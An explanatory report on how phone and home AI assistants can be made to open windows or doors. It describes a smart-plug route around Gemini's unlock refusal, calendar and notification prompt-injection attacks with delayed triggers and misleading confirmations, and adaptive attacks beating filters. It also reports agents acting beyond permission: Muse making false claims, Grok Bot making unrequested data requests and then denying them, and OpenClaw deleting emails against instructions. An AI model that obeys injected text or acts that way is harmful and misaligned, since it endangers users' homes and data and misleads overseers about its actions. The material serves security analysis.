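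When Gemini doesn't support an action, it opens the Google Home app or provides a link, and the user presses the button herself. The decision remains hers as long as the assistant can't press buttons in other apps. Infobae reports that Google has been extending a Gemini feature that carries out tasks in apps, such as ordering food. Google's rule about unlocking appears in its instructions for the Google Home connection, so the rule alone doesn't show what an assistant that can operate the screen could do in a lock manufacturer's app.

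Amazon and Apple have traditionally allowed spoken unlocking after a further check. Alexa could unlock a compatible door if the owner had enabled the feature and gave a PIN, while Siri on an iPhone required the user to unlock the phone first. These rules predate the companies' newer assistants, so they are weaker evidence about current products than Google's 2026 documentation is about Gemini. But they show that an assistant can require a further check instead of refusing the request. A PIN would protect the door less if it became part of the text that the model reads, because the assistant might be able to reuse it without asking.

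### Opening a lock through a smart plug

An assistant that can't unlock a door directly may still be able to control another device that triggers the lock. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a thread on the user forum of Wyze, a maker of smart-home devices, Joe complained that he could no longer unlock his door by voice as he pulled into the driveway. Another user suggested using a spare smart plug with nothing connected to it. Gemini was allowed to turn on plugs, and a rule in the Wyze app would unlock the door whenever that plug turned on.

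The person who suggested this did so for convenience and called it "suboptimal". Someone who tried it couldn't make it work with Wyze and Google alone, but succeeded with IFTTT, a service that connects products from different companies through "if this, then that" rules. The post is one person's report rather than a controlled test, but the method uses ordinary automation and doesn't require a flaw in Gemini or the lock.

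Wyze requires a separate Google Home PIN setting for every lock. The workaround avoids the PIN because Google checks only the device that Gemini controls directly, in this case a plug that needs no PIN. Switching on the plug triggers Wyze's rule, which unlocks the door using the permission the owner gave when he created the rule. The rule is another confused deputy, because anyone or anything that can switch on the plug can use it to unlock the door.

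That group may be larger than the owner expects. It can include other household members, other services connected to the plug and, if Gemini treats the plug as a non-sensitive device, possibly someone holding the owner's locked phone. An outsider's message could also open the door if it led the assistant to switch on the plug, much as a calendar invitation led Gemini to open windows in the demonstration mentioned earlier. The message wouldn't need to mention a door, so a filter looking for requests to unlock one would probably miss it.

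In May 2026, Google introduced automations that start when a camera recognises an event the user has described, such as a delivery or a particular person getting out of a car. If the tenant connected such an event to the spare plug, a recognition error could open her door without any request to the assistant. Google was more cautious when it added security systems to its automations in January, letting them arm a system but not disarm it. A similar rule for locks would let automations lock a door but not unlock it. But Wyze or IFTTT would also have to apply the rule to stop the plug workaround, because Google never receives the unlocking command.

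### What researchers found in SmartThings

Security researchers documented the underlying problem long before assistants used language models. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash analysed the source code of 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. They found that more than 55% received more access than they needed because the platform's permissions were too broad.

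An app that locked the door automatically, for example, needed only the lock command, but SmartThings grouped locking and unlocking in one permission, so the app could also unlock the door. The platform called these groups "capabilities", but they were much less specific than Hardy's. SmartThings also failed to protect some of the messages that devices sent to apps, including messages containing door codes.

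The researchers then built four demonstration attacks. One secretly added a door code, another stole existing codes, and the other two disabled a home's vacation mode and set off a false fire alarm. These attacks showed that the excess permissions could cause real harm, although the 55% figure counts all apps with unnecessary access, whether or not they misused it. Samsung has since replaced the app system they studied, so the figure doesn't describe SmartThings today.

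*Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich et al., 2017) later examined 19,323 IFTTT rules, which users create to connect services to one another. It classified about half as potentially unsafe because they could expose private information or let a less trusted source affect a more trusted one. The Wyze workaround does the latter, since anyone allowed to use the plug can affect the lock. Many of the rules would cause no harm in practice, because the risk depends on who can trigger them and what they control. But a platform that checks each device separately can't tell which rules are harmless and which could open the front door.

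Gemini's connection to Google Home has a weakness similar to that of the old SmartThings permissions. Under Google's standard connection, the tenant can't make full use of her assistant for lights and heating without also giving it access to the other devices in her home. Google partly compensates by refusing to unlock doors, but this rule only blocks certain actions, and the permission still covers all those devices.

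### When the lock itself is at fault

A stranger can also open a smart lock without using an assistant. In November 2026, *A smart lock opens the front door* (Rojas, 2026) described eleven flaws in Nuki products, some of which could let an attacker open a door. The security company NCC Group had already published these flaws in July 2022 in *Technical Advisory* (Romero, 2022), after Nuki released fixes that June.

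The flaw most relevant to doors involved Bluetooth commands. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2022-32507*, an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute, the lock failed to check what different accounts were allowed to do, so accounts with few privileges could send commands that Nuki had intended only for privileged ones. Rojas writes that the lock accepted commands from devices that had never proved they were authorised, which is a broader claim than the entry supports. Nuki fixed the flaw in software version 3.3.5 for the Smart Lock 3.0 and version 2.12.4 for the Smart Lock 2.0.

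The Nuki lock failed to enforce authorisation. When an assistant opens a door by mistake, the lock may be enforcing authorisation correctly, because the command comes from an account with permission to unlock. Updating the lock's software would fix the Bluetooth flaw but wouldn't stop the assistant from unlocking the door. Disconnecting the assistant would remove its access, but a stranger outside could still exploit the flaw if the lock hadn't been updated.

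Locks that open as their owner approaches are also vulnerable to relay attacks. An attacker extends the phone's radio signal so that the phone seems closer to the door than it is. This gets past the lock's check for the user's presence, and the attacker doesn't need to steal her key or influence her assistant. Locks that measure distance with ultra-wideband can make this attack harder, which is one reason to prefer them to locks that judge distance by Bluetooth signal strength.

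European law now makes manufacturers more responsible for these flaws. The first reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, and connected products placed on the EU market must meet all of its requirements from 11 December 2027, according to a Nuki press release in Hartware's *CRA-Start* (2026). Nuki says the law confirms its own approach to security, but this is a manufacturer's assessment of itself. Better locks would help the tenant, but even a flawless lock would open for the plug rule because she would have authorised that rule herself.

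## How can a stranger's message make the assistant act?

A stranger who has no login for the tenant's lock and no key in her phone's wallet can still send her a message containing instructions for her assistant. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term for this attack, "prompt injection", to September 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases.

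### Commands and data in one stream

SQL injection exploits websites that paste what a visitor types into a form, such as a surname, into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a surname, the database may carry it out. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database treats the surname as data whatever it contains.

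A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with no separate channel for instructions. Developers put markers around the different parts and train the model to give the user's request priority over the text of a message. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, which an unusual message can override. The same message can work once and fail again later, because models usually generate text partly at random.

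Developers can't train the model to ignore every instruction in a message either. If the clinic asks the tenant to confirm her appointment by Thursday and she tells her assistant to deal with it, she wants the assistant to follow the clinic's instruction. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it, what the user asked for and what the action would do. The model has to judge all this from the text it receives, and a stranger may have written some of that text to mislead it.

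Brodt and colleagues think that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection understates the danger. SQL injection mostly affects the database, whereas prompt injection can reach anything the assistant has permission to use.

### The calendar invitation

The best-documented attack on a home through a phone assistant started with a calendar invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts and homes to test Google's Gemini on the web and on phones, as well as the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They assumed the attacker knew the victim's email address and could send her an invitation, an email or a shared document. The attacker needed an ordinary laptop but no expertise in attacking AI models.

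The attacker put the instruction in the invitation's title. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds, so the victim's settings determined whether the invitation appeared in her calendar without any action from her. The researchers thought that most people keep the default setting, but gave no figures. They also noted that a stricter setting wouldn't stop a former friend or a colleague whom the calendar already treats as a known sender.

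Gemini had a safeguard that should have stopped a calendar entry from controlling the windows. A main model, the orchestrator, plans each task and passes parts of it to specialized agents, such as one for the calendar and one for Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and agents do not share their working text. But each agent must return its output to the orchestrator, and the researchers used that output to carry their instruction.

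When the victim asked about her upcoming events, the calendar agent read the invitation's title and returned it to the orchestrator. The title contained an instruction for Gemini to wait and act only after the user had said something ordinary, such as thanks. This delayed trigger bypassed the safeguard because Gemini took no action while it read the calendar. When the user then thanked Gemini, the orchestrator started the Google Home agent, apparently in response to her, and the windows opened. Other invitations switched on the boiler and the lights in the same way.

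The paper lists fourteen scenarios in five classes and rates the risk of each.

| How the attack worked | Scenarios | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| It changed what Gemini said in one conversation | Offensive speech, spam, phishing | High, medium, very high |
| It changed Gemini's saved memory | Disinformation | Low |
| It misused the agent that had read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium |
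| It started another Gemini agent | Opening windows, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights | Critical, high, high |
| It started another app on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming her video, stealing meeting titles, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Medium, high, critical, very high, critical, critical |

For disinformation, the researchers relied on someone else's earlier demonstration. They also described how a worm could spread, but did not report a test in which one did. The theft of meeting titles matters most for the tenant's calendar. Gemini opened a web address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings, so the server at that address received them. If Gemini had read the title of the tenant's medical appointment, a similar attack could have sent it to a stranger, even if her calendar's provider could never read it.

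The attack opened windows, and an open ground-floor window may be enough for a burglar to get in. It did not open locked doors. The paper mentions unlocking doors only as something a burglar might want to do, and Gemini had separate limits on locks, as the previous section described.

### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from a standard for car security, ISO/SAE 21434. Each threat received an impact rating, which was the highest of its ratings for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. Its likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. For most scenarios, including the windows, the paper's descriptions give these scores:

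- equipment, 3, because a laptop was enough;
- expertise, 2, roughly a computing degree;
- opportunity, 3, because the attacker could strike at any time;
- knowledge, 2, because he needed the victim's email address;
- preparation, 3, because it took less than a day;
- user interaction, 2, because people often ask about their calendar.

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and the researchers called any average of 2.4 or higher "very likely". The windows received the highest impact rating for privacy, because somebody could photograph the resident through them, and the second highest for safety, because of burglars. Combined with the likelihood, these ratings made the risk "critical". The boiler's impact was only moderate, so its risk was "high".

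"Very likely" describes how easy an attack is to mount. None of the six scores measures how often Gemini obeys the message or how often criminals try such an attack, so the tenant can't use the ratings to work out her chance of coming home to open windows. The paper's headline figure of 73% for threats that pose a high to critical risk is slightly too high, because its own list puts ten of the fourteen threats in that range, which is 71%.

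The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google had extended its requests for user confirmation to more sensitive actions, including device control, tightened its handling of suspicious web addresses and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. It tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its products.

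### A text message and a misplaced "yes"

One of the three researchers, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, soon found a way around the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how he replaced the calendar invitation with a text message. On Android, Gemini can read a user's notifications aloud, so the attacker only had to send a message that triggered a notification. The message could arrive through SMS, WhatsApp, Slack or Signal, and the phone needed no malicious app. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this attack, because Signal protects every message on its way to the phone, including the attacker's.

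Google's changes worked at first, and Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old delayed trigger. But he noticed that Gemini would open the window if it had first asked the user whether to open it and she had said yes. He concluded from trial and error that Google's check probably compared the user's last words with Gemini's last output to see whether her "yes" made sense as permission. Google hasn't confirmed how the check worked.

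If he was right, the check could not detect whether the user had understood the question. Yair's message made Gemini produce two questions at once. One was about opening the window, and it was either in a language the user didn't speak or in on-screen text that the voice assistant didn't read aloud. The other was a harmless question spoken in English. When the user answered the question she understood, Gemini's record of the conversation showed her agreeing to open the window.

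This mistake is easier to make by voice. Someone who asks for her messages while driving isn't looking at the screen, and Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, so a quick "yes" is the natural reply. The tenant might give permission while driving home without knowing that she had been asked for it.

With this method, Yair again controlled windows and other home devices and made a phone join a Zoom call and stream video. Unlike in the calendar attack, he also made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read her recent messages. Separately, he made Gemini announce invented messages as if they came from real contacts, without knowing the contacts' names in advance. This didn't require the user's "yes", because Gemini only had to read out something false. A fake message from the tenant's landlord could ask her to leave the street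 door open, so an attacker wouldn't have to get past a lock or smart-home rule.

SafeBreach told Google about these attacks on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement on the calendar work. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved content classifier had stopped them. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone has used the technique outside the research. Still, Yair got past the defences Google had installed by changing how a question reached the user. Nassi and colleagues had estimated that getting past a full set of defences would take an AI expert several months and a cluster of specialised processors. Yair's success doesn't disprove that estimate, because their set included measures that Google isn't known to have adopted.

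### From entry to final action

Brodt and colleagues call such malicious text "promptware" because it can work in stages, like conventional malware. Their "kill chain", the security term for the steps of an attack, has seven stages, four of which explain most of what happened in the Gemini attacks. They classified the calendar attack as shown below, and the notification column applies their stages to SafeBreach's account.

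| Stage | Calendar attack | Notification attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: the text reaches the model | The title of an invitation | A message that produces a notification |
| Persistence: the text can act again later | The invitation stays in the calendar, where Gemini may read it again | A false memory or a scheduled task |
| Movement: the attack reaches another agent or app | From the calendar to Google Home, Zoom or the browser | From notifications to Google Home or Zoom |
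| Final action | Opening windows, streaming video, sending out meeting titles | Opening windows, streaming video |

The other stages are getting past the model's refusals, exploring what the assistant can reach, and receiving new orders from the attacker over the internet. An attack can skip stages or combine them. By the paper's count, the calendar attack went through five stages, because the delayed trigger also got past a restriction.

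A malicious calendar entry can affect Gemini again only when Gemini reads it, and the tenant can end the danger by deleting the entry. But if the stranger's instruction is saved in the assistant's long-term memory, it can affect every later conversation, including those on her other devices, even after she deletes the message that put it there. She might therefore think she has dealt with the attack while the assistant is still using the instruction.

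Separating the stages also shows where a defence can still help after an attacker gets in. Disconnecting Google Home wouldn't stop the invitation from reaching the model, but it would stop the attacker from opening a window through Google Home. Brodt and colleagues found that developers have concentrated on defending against the early stages. Their survey lists only three defences against movement between apps, agents or devices, and none against an attack that explores what the assistant can reach.

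They also examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 involved four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. But the sample consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. Researchers may have become more ambitious because simple attacks no longer impressed people, so the increase is weak evidence of what criminals do.

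### Filters and trained resistance

Developers have two common ways to stop an attack at entry. They can add a filter, usually a smaller model, that blocks any incoming text it classifies as an attack. Or they can train the assistant's own model on examples of injected text until it learns to ignore such text.

Both can look excellent when researchers test them with a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against adaptive attackers, who see what fails and change their approach. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from misusing a model, and the rest to stop prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

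Filters did badly against a program that repeatedly rewrote its attacks. The program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful messages looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of innocent mail. Google (2026) had a related problem when it searched public web pages for injected instructions. Most of the text it found at first was harmless, and much of that was in articles explaining prompt injection.

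Training did no better in these tests. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection, but the adaptive search raised this to 96%. The training had taught the model to resist attacks like those in its examples, and the search looked for different ones.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger texting the tenant would lack. The search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer, and it had plenty of computing power. The stranger sees no score and may not learn whether the tenant's assistant read his message. But he can buy the same phone, set up the same assistant and test messages on it until one works. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, since they are easy to install and stop some careless attacks.

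Nasr and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about Google's fixes. A classifier that stops the messages SafeBreach reported has passed a test against known attacks, but most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed such tests too.

### What a 1% success rate means

A public competition gives a better idea of how often a single attempt works. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, invited people to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, some of them in home automation. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

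A low rate per attempt can still produce a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt works with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 200 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Halving the chance per attempt to 0.5% lowers this only to about 63%. To bring the attacker's overall chance down to 1% over 200 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.005% (one in 20,000).

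The formula also helps explain why published rates differ so much. The competition counted successes per attempt, which corresponds to *p*. An adaptive search keeps trying attacks on each test task, and the task counts as a success if any attack works, which is closer to the formula's result. The same model can therefore have an attack success rate below 1% in one study and above 90% in another without either study being wrong.

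Neither figure applies directly to the tenant. Competitors saw the conversation before their attack and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. A message also counts as an attempt only if the assistant reads it, and 200 strange texts from an unknown number would probably make the tenant suspicious. An attacker who doesn't care whose window opens could instead send one message to each of 200 people.

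Independence fails in several ways, and they don't all help the same side:

- **Repeated messages.** If the stranger sends the same text 200 times, a model that rejects it once will probably keep rejecting it. In the extreme case, where 1% of texts always work and the rest never do, sending one text 200 times leaves his chance at 1%.
- **Differences between assistants.** Suppose that half of all assistants are immune and the other half have a *p* of 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of breaking into a randomly chosen assistant in 200 attempts is about 49%, because no number of attempts will work on the immune half.
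- **Shared weaknesses.** Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. If 200 people use the same assistant, one successful message may work on many of them at once, while an unsuccessful one may work on nobody.
- **Learning.** An attacker who studies his failures can raise *p* as he goes, and the formula then gives too low a figure. A company that notices the attempts can update its filter and lower *p* for the rest.

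In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. This suggests that the average success rate stayed steady, but it doesn't show that the attempts were independent. The total combines attempts by many people, some much more skilled than others, who could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan, which organised that competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Models have improved since the original competition. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from it. They also tried the only adaptive attack program whose code was publicly available,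 and it rarely succeeded even against older models. A stranger who copies last year's attacks will probably fail against a current assistant.

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker made up of teams of AI agents that look for a working message together. Each team starts with a different strategy. The agents test their attempts, compare scores and leave notes for one another, so that each can build on what the others have found.

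The researchers tested the attack on 100 invented tasks. In one, the user asked for a tutoring session, and the attacker had to make the model record health measurements as well. The unwanted action was usually harmless because the researchers were testing whether the model would follow an outsider's instruction at all, not whether it would recognise a dangerous one. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended settings.

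Sufficiently capable attackers reliably fooled even models that had done well in earlier tests, and every model's resistance fell as the attacker became more capable. If a defence depends only on the model, developers will have to keep improving that model as attackers get better models too. These results don't show that the same attacker could open the tenant's window, because a model might be more suspicious of an instruction to unlock or open something than of one to record a blood pressure reading.

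The researchers had also switched off the defences that Google places around Gemini, so they measured the model's own resistance. On the tenant's phone, even if a message fooled Gemini, those defences might still require confirmation or block the action. An assistant built on a model that anyone can download might depend even more on such defences, since Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's 4.1 Flash all showed very little resistance despite doing well on ordinary tests of ability.

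## Do assistants exceed their permissions when nobody attacks them?

In 2026, users of Muse, Grok Bot and other assistants reported actions that they had not asked for or had tried to rule out. Their accounts mention no attacker and no hidden instruction. At least four explanations are possible in such a case:

- The user granted a broad permission, and the assistant used all of it.
- The assistant pursued the user's task by a means that nobody had approved, as in the gym booking.
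- The provider's systems mixed up two users and gave one of them the other's data.
- The model invented something, such as a purchase that never took place.

A strange message from an assistant is not enough to show that it exceeded its permissions. The message could come from a mix-up between users, which is a data leak, or the assistant could have invented it, possibly without accessing anybody's data.

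### Muse and the keyboard buyer

Meta designed Muse with a check that might have stopped it from giving Matt Robb's home address to a stranger. According to Meta (2026), a separate program called Sentinel runs beside Muse and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Muse is supposed to ask about sensitive actions but proceed with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives worried that people who had to approve every small step would start approving requests without reading them.

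This design may explain why Muse didn't ask Robb before sharing his address. He had chosen "always allow" for his Marketplace profile, and if Sentinel treated replies to buyers as already authorised, it worked as designed when it allowed this. Meta says users can limit a permission to a single task, transaction or period, and a narrower permission might have led Muse to ask first. This is an inference from Meta's description, because neither Robb's account nor Meta's reply includes Sentinel's record of the sale.

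Muse told the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" without evidence that Robb was at home and waiting. Its permission to send messages doesn't explain that claim. The model probably wrote what a seller usually writes when a buyer arrives. So this sale may have involved both a broad permission and a made-up claim.

The public evidence consists mainly of Robb's social media posts and his interview with the Associated Press. Meta contacted him about what had gone wrong and acknowledged the separate pricing error, which gives his account some support. He reviews consumer technology and was trying Muse as an experiment, so he may have been quicker than most people to let it handle a sale, but he was also better prepared to understand a permission screen. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, according to the Los Angeles Times, though he would consider using it again.

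Meta says Muse shows users a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Even if the trail listed the pickup, it could have protected Robb only if he had read it before the buyer set off.

### Bank balances from nowhere

A Meta employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tide times received a regular message with an extra line showing a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He wrote to colleagues that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared that he was seeing someone else's balances.

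Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts, including his, for the investigation in The Straits Times, which also covered the Signal messages. Other employees described answers to a childcare request they hadn't made and to career questions they hadn't asked. Some said Muse had reported transactions that never occurred, or had made up prices for products they did buy, which cost them money. One said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

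Meta said that many of the suspected account mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning the model had invented the information, and that it had already addressed them. This does not rule out that other mix-ups were real, and hallucination explains the messages better than the bookings. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to anyone.

Both explanations fit the fishing message. A balance given to the cent looks authentic, but a language model can easily invent one. Some of the other messages read like replies to questions the recipient had never sent. The system could have delivered one user's reply to another, or the model could have invented both the question and its answer.

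Meta's separate virtual machines make a mix-up less likely but don't rule it out. If many users' requests go through the same servers to reach the model, an ordinary software error there could send a reply to the wrong machine. Meta hasn't reported such an error.

A tester could check for a mix-up by storing a long random string in one account and watching for it in others. If the string appeared in another account, that would be strong evidence of a mix-up, because a model has practically no chance of inventing the same string. If it never appeared, Meta would still have to check its records for the days when employees complained, because a brief fault might have ended before the test.

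The Airbnb booking is easier to investigate, because a reservation in Airbnb's records would show that Muse took a real action, though not why. The employee might have asked for trip ideas, or given Muse standing permission to book. Reuters' account doesn't include the conversation before the booking, so it is unclear whether Muse ignored a limit or took a vague request too far.

### An email that Instinct sent

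Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, gave an assistant called Instinct access to her email in 2026. It sent a message from her account without asking her. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* describes the email as innocuous, but Stanton said the episode broke her trust, and she disconnected her account.

Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. That statement doesn't explain why Instinct sent the email. The account connection must have allowed Instinct to send email, so the simplest explanation is that its permissions were broad, unless Stanton had also told it to ask first. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch report.

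The database also lists a report that Instinct summarised another user's emails after he disconnected his Google account. If that report is accurate, Instinct was using copies it had kept.

### Thirty-one requests by Grok Bot

Grok Bot is xAI's assistant for working in a company's email, calendar and other tools. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) describes two of these bots, which together made 31 unprompted requests for employees' data over five days. NewCore sells a gateway between assistants and a company's apps, and its own employees' bots had to use it. The gateway held each request, notified the employee, and let the request expire if the employee didn't approve it within three minutes. None of the 31 requests reached any data.

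The first employee had asked the bot to look at his calendar. The bot requested the calendar again at 18:50 and 19:40 that evening and three times the next day, according to BuzzArena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*. NewCore then set up a bot on a second employee's account to see whether it would do the same.

The second employee gave the bot several tasks and approved each read for that call only. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* reports that the bot offered to set up routines to prepare a morning briefing, count code changes each night, repeat other analyses and accept meeting invitations. The employee refused four times, and the bot replied that it would not set up any routines and would stop suggesting them. Their conversation ended at 16:14. At 7:46 the next morning, with no new instruction, the bot requested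 access to the employee's Google Calendar. It requested access to Gmail and the code-sharing service GitHub a minute later, and had made twelve requests by the end of the morning.

NewCore's press release says the employee declined offers of recurring check-ins. Its blog post, as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, makes a stronger claim, that the employee told the bot four times not to act on its own. The list of offers supports the press release's milder version, because refusing a nightly count of code changes doesn't clearly tell the bot to stay out of the calendar. The approvals are better evidence than the refusals of what the employee allowed, because each one covered a single read.

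xAI's support team confirmed that the requests came from "proactive check-ins", a built-in feature that looks through connected apps for work the bot could offer to do. At the time, neither users nor administrators could switch it off. xAI added a setting for administrators on 12 November, eight days after NewCore had reported its findings, but left the check-ins on by default. NewCore says that xAI's documentation mentioned the check-ins without explaining that they could read data from connected apps. The company didn't answer questions from Ars Technica, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*.

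xAI's confirmation makes the basic finding credible, even though NewCore has a commercial interest in it. The exact count is less certain. It comes from NewCore's own logs of two accounts, which nobody has publicly verified. The gateway may also have affected the number, since a bot that never receives the calendar might request it more often than one that has just read it.

These check-ins are an example of a broad grant, because xAI interpreted every customer's connection to an app as permission to look there at any time. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the problem lies with corporations that deploy autonomous AI and then avoid responsibility for the harm. His criticism applies to xAI because it chose to build the check-ins and leave them on. Meta's terms of service, by contrast, hold users responsible for what Muse does.

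Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* notes that all 31 requests were for reading, although the connections also let the bot send emails, change calendar events and post messages. A similar check-in on the tenant's phone wouldn't open her door if it only read data, but it could read about her medical appointment before she had mentioned the plumber. Without a gateway like NewCore's, she might never find out.

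Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* relays the case of a technology executive who connected Grok Bot to his bank account in October and then discovered that it had posted his banking information in a company Slack channel. The brief account leaves out what he had asked the bot to do, so the cause could be broad permissions or a badly executed task.

### An instruction that disappeared

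None of the four explanations fully accounts for what happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She asked OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer to shut it down.

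Yue believes the model lost her instruction to wait when the software summarized earlier text, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches that limit, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger it. If the summary left out her instruction, the model still had a task involving deletion and permission to delete, but no text telling it to ask.

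She wasn't certain of this. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in OpenClaw's settings files, but said she might have missed one.

If Yue is right, her instruction failed because it existed only as text in the conversation. The refusals in the Grok Bot case had a similar weakness, because the employee gave them in the chat while xAI's servers started the check-ins separately. The tenant could tell her assistant not to unlock the door until she has spoken to the plumber, but this would protect her only while the instruction remained in the text the model reads. A setting in the lock's own software would remain when that text was summarised.

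### What logs could settle

An investigator would need several records to distinguish these explanations, and some of them belong to different companies.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Case it may fit |
|---|---|---|
| A broad grant | An earlier permission that covers the action | Robb's address, Grok Bot's check-ins |
| An unapproved means | A task from the user, followed by a route to it that she had not authorised | The gym booking |
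| Mixed-up users | The same data in another user's account, or a reply sent to the wrong account | The bank balances |
| Invention | A statement with no matching data in anything the model had received | The bank balances, "Yep, I'm here!" |
| A lost instruction | The instruction in the model's earlier input but not in its later input | Yue's inbox |

The log should therefore keep any summary that replaced part of the text the model read, as well as the text itself. It should also record which tool the model called, what the tool returned, and whether a user's message or an automatic schedule started the work. Without that last item, an investigator couldn't tell whether a request for the tenant's calendar at 7:46 came from her asking about her day or from a schedule that ran while she was asleep.

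Usually only the provider can check for a mix-up, because this requires comparing several users' data. The bank or lock company can confirm whether a transaction happened or a door was unlocked. But complete logs create a privacy problem, because a record of everything the model read from the tenant's encrypted calendar would be another readable copy of it.

Asking the assistant what it did is a poor substitute for checking a log. When the NewCore employee asked Grok Bot about its activity, it checked its history and replied that it had not contacted any of the five services and had been inactive overnight. The gateway's log showed otherwise. NewCore thought the bot's history probably didn't include the background check-ins, in which case the bot could have given a wrong answer without intending to deceive.

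Muse also told some employees about transactions that had never happened, so an assistant's claim that it did something is no more reliable than its denial. If the tenant asked whether her assistant had unlocked the door, its answer could give her a reason to check the lock's log, but couldn't replace the log.

### How often does this happen?

These cases show that assistants can exceed what users expect without an attacker, but they don't show how often. Reuters reviewed about two dozen posts by Meta employees, many of them made in a group for reporting problems. Calculating a rate would require the number of tasks those employees gave Muse, which Reuters doesn't report. Muse's download count, more than 10 million within about two months of its launch, can't be used instead because the downloads weren't limited to those employees.

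We can't estimate from news stories how often assistants exceed their permissions. Suppose a million people each give an assistant one task a day, and it exceeds its permissions once in 100,000 tasks. There would be ten incidents a day, enough for a steady supply of alarming stories, although the average user would wait more than 270 years to experience an incident. If the rate were one in 100, there would be 10,000 incidents a day, but the number of stories might be similar, because journalists wouldn't report thousands of unwanted emails.

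Nathan Calvin of the AI policy non-profit Encode told the Daily Caller News Foundation that many more incidents probably never become public. This is plausible, especially when the only trace is a background request that the user can't see, but it is an opinion and doesn't provide a rate either. Calvin also thought that, in the near term, people were more likely to be harmed by someone deliberately misusing AI than by an assistant acting on its own.

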